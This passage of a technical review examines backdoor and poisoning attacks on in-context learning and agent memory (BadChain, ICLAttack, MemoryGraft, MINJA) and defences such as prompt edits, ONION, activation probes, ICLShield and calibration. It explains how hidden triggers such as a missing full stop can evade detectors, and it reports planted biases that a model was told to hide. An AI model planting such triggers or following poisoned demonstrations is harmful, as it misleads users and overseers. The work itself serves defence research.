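Swapping labels hardly worked on problems that require several steps. Xiang and colleagues tried it on arithmetic, common-sense questions and a letter puzzle, and the success rate never exceeded 18.3%. Their own attack, BadChain, puts the trigger in the question of some demonstrations and, after the correct reasoning, adds a false step that mentions the trigger and changes the result. In the arithmetic tasks, the extra step multiplied the answer by 2.1.

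Across six tasks, BadChain's average success rate was 76.6% on Llama 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on PaLM 2 and 97.0% on GPT-4. Accuracy on clean questions usually changed little. On a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 scored 91.2% with the ordinary prompt and 90.9% with a poisoned one.

Those averages count answers in which the model carried out the planted step, even if it had already made an arithmetic mistake. Xiang and colleagues also counted how often the model reached exactly the answer the attacker wanted. On harder mathematics problems, Llama 2 wrote the extra step up to 89% of the time but reached the attacker's exact answer in no more than 7% of cases. It could solve only about a third of these problems without an attack. An attacker therefore needs a capable model only when the goal is a particular number rather than any wrong answer.

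Sampling ten answers and taking the most common one did not help. The attack's success rate was as high or higher in 41 of 48 comparisons, presumably because a majority vote removes random mistakes and this one is systematic. Moving the trigger, which the demonstrations had at the end of the question, did help on some tasks. When the researchers put it in the middle of a new school arithmetic problem, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 97% to 6%, but on yes-or-no questions it stayed at 100%.

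BadChain has a strong influence, but its rule is not covert in the sense used here, because the model writes out the planted step, including the trigger, where anyone who reads the reasoning can see it. When Xiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 what the trigger meant, it could usually explain. When the demonstrations had altered answers but no extra step, it replied that the trigger phrase had no significant role. In this case, a rule the model could state was much more effective than one it had to infer from the answers.

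### Learning the task and the planted rule together

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, explain these attacks by extending the Bayesian account of in-context learning. They suppose that the model learns two rules from a poisoned prompt, the task and the planted rule, and that its answer depends on their relative strength. If $S$ is the set of demonstrations and $R$ is the odds on the task rule over the planted one, they derive the bound

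$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \le \frac{1}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{p(\text{task} \mid S)}{p(\text{planted} \mid S)} = \frac{p(\text{task})}{p(\text{planted})}\; a^m\, c^n$$

The prompt has $m$ poisoned and $n$ clean demonstrations. The factor $a$ is the probability of a poisoned demonstration's label under the task rule, divided by its probability under the planted rule. The factor $c$ is the same ratio for a clean demonstration. Since $c$ should be greater than 1, Ren and colleagues base their proposed defence on adding more clean demonstrations.

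In the invented figures from the message sorter, the task rule starts with odds of 50 to 1 in its favour, and each correct label has a probability of 0.9 under the task rule and 0.99 under the planted rule. With these figures, six poisoned but correctly labelled demonstrations lower the odds only to about 28 to 1, even if the clean ones don't help at all, so the attack should succeed about 3% of the time. Wrong labels are far more powerful, because each has a probability of only 0.1 under the task rule. Two would be enough to make the planted rule more likely.

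On these figures, the account fits GPT-4's vulnerability when all the reviews were negative and eight had the wrong label. It does not fit the results with mixed reviews, where about four labels were wrong and GPT-4 still mostly ignored the trigger. A model that expects a few labelling mistakes might behave that way, but the account includes only two rules. It also does not easily explain ICLAttack's 95% success on the OPT models, unless those models gave the planted rule a very high prior. A simpler explanation seems to be that they copied whatever followed the trigger.

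The bound is weaker than it looks. The proof treats the probabilities of the two rules as independent, but if there are only two rules, their probabilities must add up to one. In that case $1/(1+R)$ is the average chance of success, and the chance for some inputs can be higher. For example, if an attack had a 90% chance of working on half the messages and a 10% chance on the rest, the supposed upper limit would be 50%, which is too low for the first half.

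As evidence for two separate rules, Ren and colleagues compared poisoned demonstrations with written instructions that stated either the task or the planted rule. In the smallest OPT model, the instructions and the demonstrations led to similar output probabilities. This similarity does not show that the model represents two rules. Jiao and colleagues found more direct evidence, though on a different task, when their probes detected both the correct operator and the corrupted one inside a model.

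### Whether stronger models are more vulnerable

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a similar finding for backdoors from the BackdoorLLM benchmark. When Ren and colleagues repeated both attacks, whether models with stronger reasoning were more susceptible depended on the attack.

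| Attack and measure | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ICLAttack, film reviews | 93.3% | 47.6% |
| BadChain, arithmetic, planted step appears | 86.3% | 98.3% |
| BadChain, arithmetic, attacker's exact answer | 8.3% | 69.1% |
| BadChain, common sense, planted step appears | 22.8% | 29.2% |

ICLAttack did even worse on OpenAI's models. For film reviews, its success rate was 6.9% on GPT-3.5 and 7.2% on GPT-4o. For news topics, the rates were 5.6% and 11.8%. Ren and colleagues give no rate for clean demonstrations, but GPT-4o misclassified about a tenth of ordinary news items, so some of the 11.8% was probably error unrelated to the attack.

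I think the two trends are compatible. Nothing in a correctly labelled demonstration requires a capable model to abandon the task, whereas BadChain demonstrates an extra step, which a more capable model is better at carrying out. Two Llama models and a few from OpenAI are not enough to establish this, particularly since they differ in training as well as ability.

The older figures are also less stable than the original paper suggests. On film reviews, ICLAttack succeeded 97.9% of the time against the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo in the original test and 33.7% in the repeat. For GPT-J on news topics, the rate fell from 94.4% to 26.3%. Some other models had identical results in both papers. Zhao, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of demonstrations affects the attack, which may explain the differences.

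The newest models in these experiments are GPT-4o and Llama 3, both from 2024, so the success rates may not hold for models from 2025 or 2026.

The triggers were also very simple. Most were a fixed word, phrase or piece of formatting, which a model can recognise without learning any structure. The closest to a grammar were sentence structures and literary styles, and in *DecodingTrust* these usually worked less well than words and sentences, even with altered labels. An attacker might prefer a trigger defined by a finite-state grammar because no single word would give it away. These experiments don't show whether a model could learn such a trigger from a few demonstrations while also doing another task.

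### Routes into the context

In the ICLAttack, BadChain and *DecodingTrust* experiments, the researchers wrote the poisoned demonstrations into the prompt themselves. They tested the effects of a pattern already in the prompt, so it remains unclear how an outsider would insert one.

That step could be difficult. Suppose a system picks 12 demonstrations at random from a large shared library, and the attack needs at least four poisoned ones, the smallest number in the main ICLAttack tests. An attacker who had supplied 5% of the library would get four or more into about one prompt in 450. An attacker who had supplied a third of it would do so in about 61% of prompts. Many systems instead retrieve examples that resemble the current input, which could help the attacker considerably because the poisoned examples and the later input share the trigger.

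*The Envelope Layer* (2026) summarises several studies of attacks on retrieval stores and agents' memories. AgentPoison hijacked agents by adding a few malicious entries to a memory or knowledge base, and PoisonedRAG studied when poisoning a knowledge base works. In MINJA, the attacker used only queries to get the agent to store records that looked like normal reasoning but included malicious steps. This resembles BadChain, except that MINJA's attacker never edited the prompt.

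MemoryGraft is closer to planted demonstrations. It stores malicious examples that look like successes. *SkillPoison* (2026) explains that this exploits an agent's tendency to imitate what worked before. SkillJack poisons the experiences from which an agent extracts reusable skills. Once the agent has turned those experiences into a skill, the backdoor can persist without the original examples.

Poisoned memory sometimes contains an explicit instruction rather than an unstated rule. *MemoryDojo* (2026) traces a case in which an instruction planted in an agent's first session was still in its memory before the twentieth. It also describes a poisoned record that was not among the main search results but reached the agent through a link to a harmless fact. Checking only the records that match a query would have missed it.

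*MemForm* (2026) distinguishes between attackers who write false content directly into an agent's memory and those who influence the experiences from which the agent forms its own memories. One of its tests, called scope poisoning, controls the contexts in which an agent gains experience and checks whether the agent forms a policy that is too broad. The message sorter would face a similar problem if a customer's carefully chosen messages led it to save a note saying that unpunctuated messages are urgent. The rule would then be stated in the sorter's memory, even though the customer never wrote it.

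The papers on ICLAttack, BadChain and ICLShield use hypothetical services to show why the attacks matter, and they report no real incident. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a company that found an emergency in the wrong queue would probably blame an ordinary model error, especially if every demonstration in the prompt was correctly labeled.

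## Detecting a hidden rule in a prompt

If the message sorter keeps moving dull questions to the front of the queue, the company can read the model's reasoning to look for the cause, but that reasoning often omits the cues that influenced the output. A more direct method is to break the suspected pattern in the prompt, keep everything else the same and compare the outputs.

### Breaking the pattern

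Suppose the company has moved the sorter to a new model, and the developer suspects that full stops still affect the labels it gives. The developer collects 200 routine questions that lack a final full stop and tests each one twice, once at the end of a patterned prompt and once at the end of a matched prompt, in which the full stops no longer correlate with the labels. The model marks 92 of the questions (46%) urgent with the patterned prompts and 42 (21%) with the matched ones.

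The estimated influence is 25 percentage points. Another sample of questions would give a slightly different figure, so the developer also needs an interval. For two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ prompts, the usual 95% interval is

$$(p_1-p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Here that gives 25 points plus or minus 9, or about 16 to 34. Chance is therefore a poor explanation of the difference.

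The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although every question appears in both. Comparing the answers question by question is more precise. If 58 questions switched to "urgent" with the pattern and 8 switched the other way, the difference would still be 25 points, but the interval would shrink to about 18 to 32.

Adding or deleting a full stop changes very little else in a prompt. A pattern in tone or topic is harder to break without changing anything else, because doing so means rewriting sentences. For their tests of hiring, loan and admissions decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues had one model write the edits and another check whether each edit changed more than it should. The check eliminated 42% of the factors they had planned to test.

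### Guessing which rule to test

A developer has to suspect that the full stops matter before removing them. The sixteen messages also differ in length, spelling, greetings, names and combinations of these, and a developer who tests enough harmless patterns will eventually find one that seems to matter. With 100 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%.

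The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of rules tried. With 100 rules, a result counts as significant only if chance would produce one that extreme at most 0.05% of the time. In the example above, the smallest significant difference would rise from about 9 points to about 16. The 25-point difference would easily pass, but the developer would usually miss a real influence of 12 points. The count has to include every rule tried, even those the developer abandoned early.

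Arcuschin and colleagues automated the guessing by having a model read 30 inputs from each task and propose factors that might affect the decision. This model did not see the answers of the model under test. To evaluate the procedure, they wrote biases into the system prompt of Gemma 3 27B and told it not to mention half of them in its reasoning. The procedure found 34 of the 40 hidden biases. It missed the other six because the model that checked the explanations misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as an admission of bias.

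That 85% is encouraging, but the biases were given as written instructions, which may influence a model more strongly than a pattern in examples does. The procedure also can't find a factor that the proposing model doesn't suggest. Its findings also vary between runs. In five runs on loan applications with Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender bias every time but a preference for proficient English only four times.

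### Testing explanations of real behaviour

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) used prompt edits to explain odd behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 30 responses to each. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picked out unexpected behaviour, proposed possible causes and tested them by editing the prompt and collecting 30 more responses per edit. Each investigation cost about one or two dollars.

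In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). It stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The original names had misled the model about the range.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that guessing a cause is often easier than it sounds. They took four published cases in which an interpretability tool, which examines a model's internal workings, had suggested why a model behaved strangely. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, the first three guesses included the published cause at least 60% of the time. However, somebody first has to notice the behaviour, and a sorter that relies on full stops can look normal in tests.

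The study also tested whether interpretability tools help predict an edit's effect. A predicting model read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools that read the activations of Gemma 3 27B. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. The scores below are areas under the curve, so guessing would score 0.5.

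| Predicting model | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools often picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly gave the cause for only three.

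These results don't cover influences of intermediate size. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 points and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less, so the test would have excluded an influence of 25 points. Still, the behaviour they studied resembles a rule picked up from a prompt in one important way, because its cause lies in the text. The same kinds of tool had done well on models fine-tuned to hide a quirk, whose activations often contain a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt.

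Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour. It improved considerably, but a Llama model trained on the same data predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. This is more evidence against the idea that a model has special access to the causes of its answers. A developer who can run the edited prompt does not need a prediction anyway.

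### Screening for unusual words

Other methods don't require anyone to name a rule in advance. ONION, a 2021 method, deletes a word if the rest of the text becomes much more predictable without it. This works well on a trigger such as a random string of letters.

A trigger can also be an ordinary sentence. Zhao, Jia and colleagues tried ONION on their correctly labelled film reviews, using five OPT models that are now obsolete. With a neutral sentence as the trigger, ONION lowered the average attack success rate from 94.3% to 87.0%. The average fell because one model's rate dropped from 85.2% to 44.7%, while in three of the others the attack succeeded slightly more often. When the trigger was a change in the words introducing the label, the average rose from 96.0% to 98.2%. ONION also deleted words the models needed, and accuracy on clean reviews fell by two or three points.

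Later tests on poisoned prompts gave similar results. Ren and colleagues found an average reduction of only 3.5 points. Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, tested ONION on GPT-OSS-20B against BadChain, the attack that adds a false reasoning step. The attack's success rate fell from between 87% and 90% to about 64%, but accuracy on clean questions also fell, by up to nine points. The attackers in these tests had not adapted their triggers to ONION. An attacker targeting the message sorter wouldn't need to, because when the trigger is a missing full stop, there is no strange word for ONION to delete.

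### Searching for features that predict labels too well

The sorter's prompt looks suspicious only when someone compares the messages with their labels. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) proposes searching for words or sentence structures that appear with one label more often than chance would explain. The paper tests this on poisoned training data, which usually contains thousands of examples, far more than a prompt does.

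With sixteen demonstrations, the search can still work if a feature matches the labels perfectly. There are 12,870 ways to choose which eight messages lack a full stop, and only two give a perfect match. The chance of such a match is 1 in 6,435, so it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 321 features.

An attacker can plant a much weaker pattern. ICLAttack sometimes used only four poisoned demonstrations. Suppose a prompt has twelve demonstrations, six with each label, and the trigger appears in four of the negative ones. There are 495 ways to place four triggers among twelve demonstrations, and 30 of them put all four under the same label. Chance would therefore produce a pattern this strong 6% of the time, which is not significant even if the developer checks no other feature. If all six negative demonstrations were poisoned, the result would be significant only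 if the developer had checked no more than 23 features.

A company that draws its demonstrations from a library of past messages can search the whole library instead. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a method suited to samples of that size. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface features, each written as a short program that can check any text. The method tests every feature against the labels, then retests the significant ones on examples set aside for this purpose. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. This is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of any false alarm.

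A feature that predicts the labels may still have no effect on the model. Ravuru and Srivastava searched for features that correlated with the labels in 5,000 examples of a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They then removed each feature from some of the texts, trying to preserve the meaning, and measured whether the model's prediction changed. BERT, an older and much smaller language model trained on that task, relied on nine of the ten features the search had selected. RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. They did not measure how often the search missed features that the models relied on.

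Ravuru and Srivastava studied accidental patterns in training data. They did not use poisoned prompts or test attackers who knew about the search. Searching a library also doesn't make every prompt drawn from it safe, because sixteen messages taken at random from a balanced library can still form a pattern.

### Asking a model to inspect the demonstrations

A developer could give the demonstrations to a second model and ask whether anything looks wrong. Critical-CoT, which Truong and Le published in April 2026, instead trains the answering model to check them itself. A separate model first wrote training examples in which the response points out a false reasoning step, names the trigger and then solves the problem normally. Truong and Le fine-tuned three models on a mix of these examples and clean ones. They then trained the models further to prefer a correct warning over a poisoned answer,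 and to prefer a normal answer over a needless warning.

The tests used BadChain prompts containing arithmetic, competition mathematics and common-sense questions. The trained models flagged 94% to 99% of the false steps. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to below 1%, and accuracy on clean questions fell by only one or two points.

The models wrongly flagged only about 1% of clean prompts, but poisoned prompts are presumably rare. If one prompt in a thousand were poisoned, a developer would see about ten false alarms for every real attack. Before the second stage of training, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly flagged 13.4% of clean prompts. Truong and Le also tried giving a model written instructions to look for backdoors, without training it for the task. In one example, the model mistook the words "For Christmas" in a harmless arithmetic problem for a trigger.

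It is less clear how well the trained models would handle new kinds of attack. Truong and Le say the two triggers in their main test, "@_@" and "In arcane parlance", did not appear in training, but elsewhere they give the same two as examples of triggers used in training. They have better evidence that the training carries over to other tasks. Models trained on arithmetic and tested on common-sense questions, or the reverse, still flagged 90% to 97% of the false steps.

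BadChain is also fairly easy to spot, because its demonstrations contain an openly pointless step. By contrast, every message in the sorter's prompt is genuine and correctly labelled, so a model that checks for bad reasoning has none to find. Truong and Le did not test correctly labelled demonstrations or triggers based on meaning, such as a topic. They report no test against an attacker who knew about the defence.

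### Reading internal activations

Detectors can also examine the model's internal activations. Most of the recent work on prompts concerns hidden instructions, which are easier to define than unstated rules because a particular piece of text is either present or absent. Developers train a linear probe on the activations to detect whether the model has read an injected instruction.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, October 2026) reports that such probes can pick up an unintended rule. It tested six open models working as agents in simulated banking, office, messaging and travel applications. In the usual test, the probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00 for area under the curve. But a simple classifier given only seven numbers, describing position in the conversation and text length, scored between 0.91 and 0.98. The attacks came at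 predictable moments and made the text longer, so a probe could do well without recognising an injected instruction.

Kale and Vishwanath used a version of the matched prompt to expose the problem. They compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection, and with a "look-alike", which kept the attack's formatting but contained a harmless notice. They then added such cases to the training data and labelled them harmless. The table gives the median percentage flagged across the six models. The middle column shows how much of the improvement came from changing the type of classifier.

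| Test case | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar applications: clean twins | 80 | 59 | 17 |
| Familiar applications: look-alikes | 98 | 95 | 11 |
| Familiar applications: attacks in plain text | 98 | 97 | 96 |
| New applications: clean twins | 70 | 39 | 6 |
| New applications: look-alikes | 94 | 81 | 10 |
| New applications: attacks in plain text | 95 | 89 | 58 |

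In familiar applications, the better training data removed most of the false alarms and hardly affected detection. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probe missed many attacks that lacked the usual formatting. In familiar applications, it also flagged a third of the harmless instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Kale and Vishwanath did not test the probe against attackers who knew about it. *BASIS* (2026), which also uses probes to detect injected instructions, includes tests against attackers who optimised their text to evade detection.

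Research on hidden triggers has mostly used models whose weights the attacker has changed. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) measured the similarity of attention patterns in three such models. The 99th percentile of similarity was between 0.97 and 1.00 when the input contained the trigger and between 0.89 and 0.93 when it did not. The difference is clear, but it doesn't show how often a detector would make mistakes. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) covers more varied backdoors, including one that activates only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Its tests included an attacker who trained the model with the defence in mind.

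Even in a tampered model, a trigger may not produce unusual activity. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models that their developers had trained to switch from English to French or German after three particular Latin words. They identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the new language. Between three and six heads were on both lists. A detector that looks for abnormal activity could therefore miss a trigger that works through the heads the model normally uses for language.

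That difficulty is probably greater for a rule planted in a prompt, because the model itself is unchanged and can follow the rule only through its normal mechanisms. The activations may still contain useful evidence, since Jiao and colleagues trained probes to look for particular operators and detected a corrupted one. A developer could train a probe on many prompts, each with a patterned version and a matched version without the pattern, much as Kale and Vishwanath used attacks and their clean counterparts. None of these studies tried that, and a probe trained on patterns in punctuation might not recognise one in tone.

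## Reducing the effect of hidden rules

A developer who knows that full stops are causing the message sorter to make mistakes can write a short program to strip the final punctuation from every demonstration and every new message. This takes little effort, but it works only when somebody has identified the feature and the task doesn't need it. Most other measures are meant to weaken patterns that nobody has found yet.

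### Balancing and varying the prompt

Balancing the labels keeps the model from favouring whichever answer appears most often. Balancing a feature within each label also means that the feature no longer predicts the label. Doing this with the full stops would turn the sorter's prompt into the matched prompt used earlier to measure influence.

Balancing demonstrations gets harder as the number of features grows. Sixteen demonstrations can show every combination of the label and three yes-or-no features once, but a fourth feature would require 32. A developer can balance more features one at a time, though combinations such as "short and without a full stop" may still predict the label. Balance also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. GPT-4o still judged skin lesions differently depending on skin tone when Xu and colleagues balanced the malignant examples.

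A developer can reduce the effect of order by running each input with several orderings and combining the answers, but this multiplies the number of model runs. It does not reduce the effect of the full-stop rule, which holds in every ordering.

In experiments by Tang and colleagues on older models, their added sentence reduced accuracy by about the same amount with four different prompt templates. Choosing the demonstrations that scored best on ordinary test data didn't prevent the loss either. The loss was smallest when they inserted the sentence at random positions instead of always at the beginning or end, so varying where a feature appears may weaken its effect.

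### Stating the rule and breaking the pattern

A developer can also write the intended rule into the prompt. For an ideal learner, an instruction changes the odds only once, while each patterned demonstration adds more evidence for the surface rule. If an instruction multiplied the odds of the urgency rule against the full-stop rule by ten, the full-stop rule in the earlier invented example would take the lead at the 66th demonstration instead of the 42nd.

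*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* proves a more general version of this. In its Bayesian model, the effect of a single instruction stays fixed as demonstrations accumulate, and repeating the instruction beside every demonstration adds no evidence. Demonstrations that distinguish the intended task from its rivals reduce the error exponentially, at a rate set by the rival hardest to distinguish from the intended task. Counterexamples should therefore be strong evidence, and in the sorter example a single one favours the intended rule by 90 to 1.

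Si and colleagues compared these measures on GPT-3 in 2023. In one test, the intended rule was whether one sentence follows from another, but the labels also matched the genre of the text. The table shows how often each model followed the intended rule when the rule and the genre pointed to different labels. Each row shows the result of one change to the original prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
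|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Counterexamples replace half the demonstrations | 53.4% | 79.2% |
| Label words that suit the intended rule | 28.5% | 74.9% |
| Written instruction | 13.5% | 86.1% |
| Explanation after each demonstration | 20.9% | 75.9% |

Eight counterexamples would make an ideal learner almost certain that genre was the wrong rule. The original model may have stopped using genre even though it scored only 53.4%, because a model that couldn't judge the sentences and had to guess would score 50%. The instruction-trained model improved more with a plain instruction than with the counterexamples.

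Even with counterexamples, the instruction-trained model still preferred sentiment to punctuation, and went by punctuation only 2% of the time. A written instruction raised this to about 15%, and an explanation after each demonstration, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark", raised it to 49.5%. A developer who wants an unusual rule probably has to state it and show how it applies.

More recent work may explain why counterexamples sometimes help. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads that carry a representation of the task, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They mixed demonstrations that fitted several rules with half as many that fitted only one. The heads paid more attention to the unambiguous demonstrations, and this preference was stronger when each demonstration could draw on the ones before it. To test the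 cause, the researchers replaced the internal signals that determine how much attention the ambiguous demonstrations attract with signals from unambiguous ones, which removed the preference.

The same sensitivity means that a mislabelled counterexample could do more harm than having none. Jiao and colleagues found that one wrong demonstration could pull small models away from a rule that all the others supported.

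### Adding clean demonstrations to a poisoned prompt

ICLShield, the defence that Ren and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds demonstrations without trying to find the poisoned ones. It works in four steps:

1. The defender obtains a separate supply of correctly labelled examples.
2. The defender compares each example's embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) with that of the suspect demonstrations and picks the most similar ones. The trigger is unknown, so the aim is to find correctly labelled text that resembles it.
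3. The defender runs the examples through the model with the suspect prompt and picks those whose correct label receives the highest probability.
4. The defender adds equal numbers from the two selections to the prompt and leaves the original demonstrations in place.

Ren and colleagues tested this on eleven open models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The attacks were BadChain and ICLAttack, including versions of ICLAttack that made a model write negative text or refuse a request. On the open models, the attack success rate fell by an average of 29.1 percentage points. Back-translation, which translates text into another language and back to disturb a trigger, lowered it by only 3.1 points. The table shows some of the ICLAttack results as percentages.

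| Task and model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, ICLShield | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, ICLShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-Neo 1.3B | 92.2 | 36.0 | 78.3 | 77.3 |
| Film reviews, Llama 3 8B | 47.6 | 17.2 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| Film reviews, OPT 66B | 100 | 76.4 | 87.6 | 68.6 |
| News topics, GPT-NeoX 20B | 20.4 | 9.3 | 69.1 | 51.9 |
| News topics, GPT-4o | 11.8 | 2.3 | 89.5 | 88.9 |

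With the defence, Llama 3 lost almost no accuracy, while GPT-NeoX lost 17 points on clean news items to prevent an attack that rarely worked. The defence was also uneven against BadChain. On school arithmetic, it reduced the share of Llama 2's answers containing the planted step from 86.3% to 14.9%, but the step still appeared in 64.3% of Llama 3's answers. The GPT-4o result is weak evidence that the defence can stop a strong attack, because the attack was weak from the start. OpenAI's models don't expose the numbers that the selection steps need, so Ren and colleagues chose the examples with an open model and reused them.

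Most of the benefit may come from adding clean examples, however they are chosen. On film reviews with GPT-Neo 1.3B, Ren and colleagues report that randomly chosen examples did 9.2 points worse than ICLShield, leaving an attack success rate of about 45%. Random selection would therefore achieve roughly 47 points of ICLShield's 56-point reduction. It also takes much less computation, since the third step requires running the model on every candidate example for each new set of demonstrations. The benefit levelled off after about six added examples.

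Their theory doesn't fully explain why adding random examples works. Suppose the planted rule is "answer negative if the trigger sentence appears, and otherwise go by sentiment". This rule and the intended one give the same label to a clean review without the trigger sentence, so adding such a review shouldn't change the odds an ideal learner assigns to the two rules. Only a positive review that contains the sentence and is labeled positive would count against the planted rule. The added examples may reduce the attention that the model gives to the poisoned ones, or make it less likely to copy the label that followed the trigger sentence.

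ICLShield also needs examples that the attacker hasn't tampered with. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors, describes an alternative called UniGuardian that doesn't need them. UniGuardian masks random words in the prompt and treats a large change in the output as a sign of an attack. This method would probably not reveal the full-stop rule, which doesn't depend on any particular word.

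### Earlier work on defensive demonstrations

Clean demonstrations first served as a defence against a different threat, an attacker who had tampered with the model's training. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) assumed that the developer controlled only the prompt. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on poisoned data, then gave it five clean demonstrations per label.

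On film reviews, randomly chosen demonstrations reduced the attack success rate from 99.1% to 17.3% when the trigger was a rare word, but only from 99.0% to 60.0% when it was a sentence. Demonstrations with a written reason for each label usually worked best, reducing these rates to 10.3% and 52.9%. Choosing demonstrations similar to the input was often worse than choosing at random. Accuracy on clean film reviews hardly changed, but on tasks with more labels it fell by around six to eight points. The longer prompts also cost more to run.

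Ren and colleagues say this earlier method doesn't work well against poisoned prompts. But their own random selection is much the same procedure, and it roughly halved the attack's success on GPT-Neo.

Mo and colleagues define clean data as examples with correct labels, whether or not they contain a trigger. This definition is reasonable when the attacker has tampered with the model, because a correctly labelled example with the trigger may even help, but it is unsafe against clean-label poisoning. Every message the attacker sent to the sorter has the correct label, so data that meets the definition could consist largely of the attacker's messages.

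### Correcting the probabilities

Contextual calibration, which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2021, leaves the prompt alone and corrects the model's answers. The developer keeps the demonstrations $C$ but replaces the new input with something meaningless, such as "N/A". If the model still prefers one label, the preference can't come from the content of a message. For each real input $x$, the developer divides the probability of each label $y$ by its probability for the meaningless input, then rescales the results to add up to one:

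$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, C)\,/\,p(y \mid \text{N/A}, C)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, C)\,/\,p(y' \mid \text{N/A}, C)}$$

Suppose twelve of the sorter's sixteen demonstrations are urgent, and the model gives "N/A" a 70% chance of being urgent and a question about parking a 60% chance. Dividing the question's chances by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "urgent" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "routine". After rescaling so that the two add up to 1, the chance that the question is urgent is 39%, so the sorter marks it routine.

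The developer measures the preference once if the demonstrations are fixed, but a system that chooses new demonstrations for every input has to measure it every time. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that contextual calibration then needs three model calls per input, and that it sometimes gave lower accuracy than no correction.

Their own method, Surprise Calibration, estimates the preference from the demonstrations. Just before the model reads each label, it assigns a probability to every possible label. If the correct label had a probability of $p$, the surprise is $-\log p$, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and 2.3 for 10%. Tan and colleagues found that a more surprising demonstration shifted later answers further towards its label, so they trained a small neural network to compute a correction for each label from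 the sequence of surprises.

Across eight datasets, including spam detection and paraphrase recognition, this raised average accuracy over uncorrected answers by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B. It needs access to the model's probabilities and labelled examples to train the network, but no extra calls for each input. A fixed correction for order would be risky, because these models were less likely to predict labels they had just seen, whereas GPT-3 had been more likely to.

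Neither method does much against a trigger, because both apply the same correction to every input that follows the same demonstrations. Suppose the sorter has no general preference between the labels, but a missing full stop makes it give a routine question a 90% probability of being urgent. Contextual calibration would divide both labels' probabilities by 0.5, which would leave the answer the same. A correction strong enough to change that answer to "not urgent" would also mark as not urgent every real emergency that the sorter had given a probability below 90%.

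Calibration could even make the full-stop rule more harmful. "N/A" has no final full stop, so the sorter might give it an 80% chance of being urgent. If the sorter gave an emergency message ending in a full stop a 70% chance, calibration would lower that to 37%, and the sorter would put the message in the wrong queue.

### Training a model to resist misleading features

Developers who can train a model may be able to teach it to rely less on features that only happen to match the labels in its context. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to do this with a transformer with 80 million parameters. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs whose background, water or land, usually matched the type of bird. A separate image model converted each photograph into a list of numbers for the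 transformer.

In ordinary training, the background is as useful for the practice questions as for the examples, so training doesn't reward the model for ignoring it. The researchers instead chose practice questions in which the background matched the bird only half the time. They also shuffled the positions of the numbers differently in each training sequence, so the model couldn't memorise the task and had to learn from the examples in its context.

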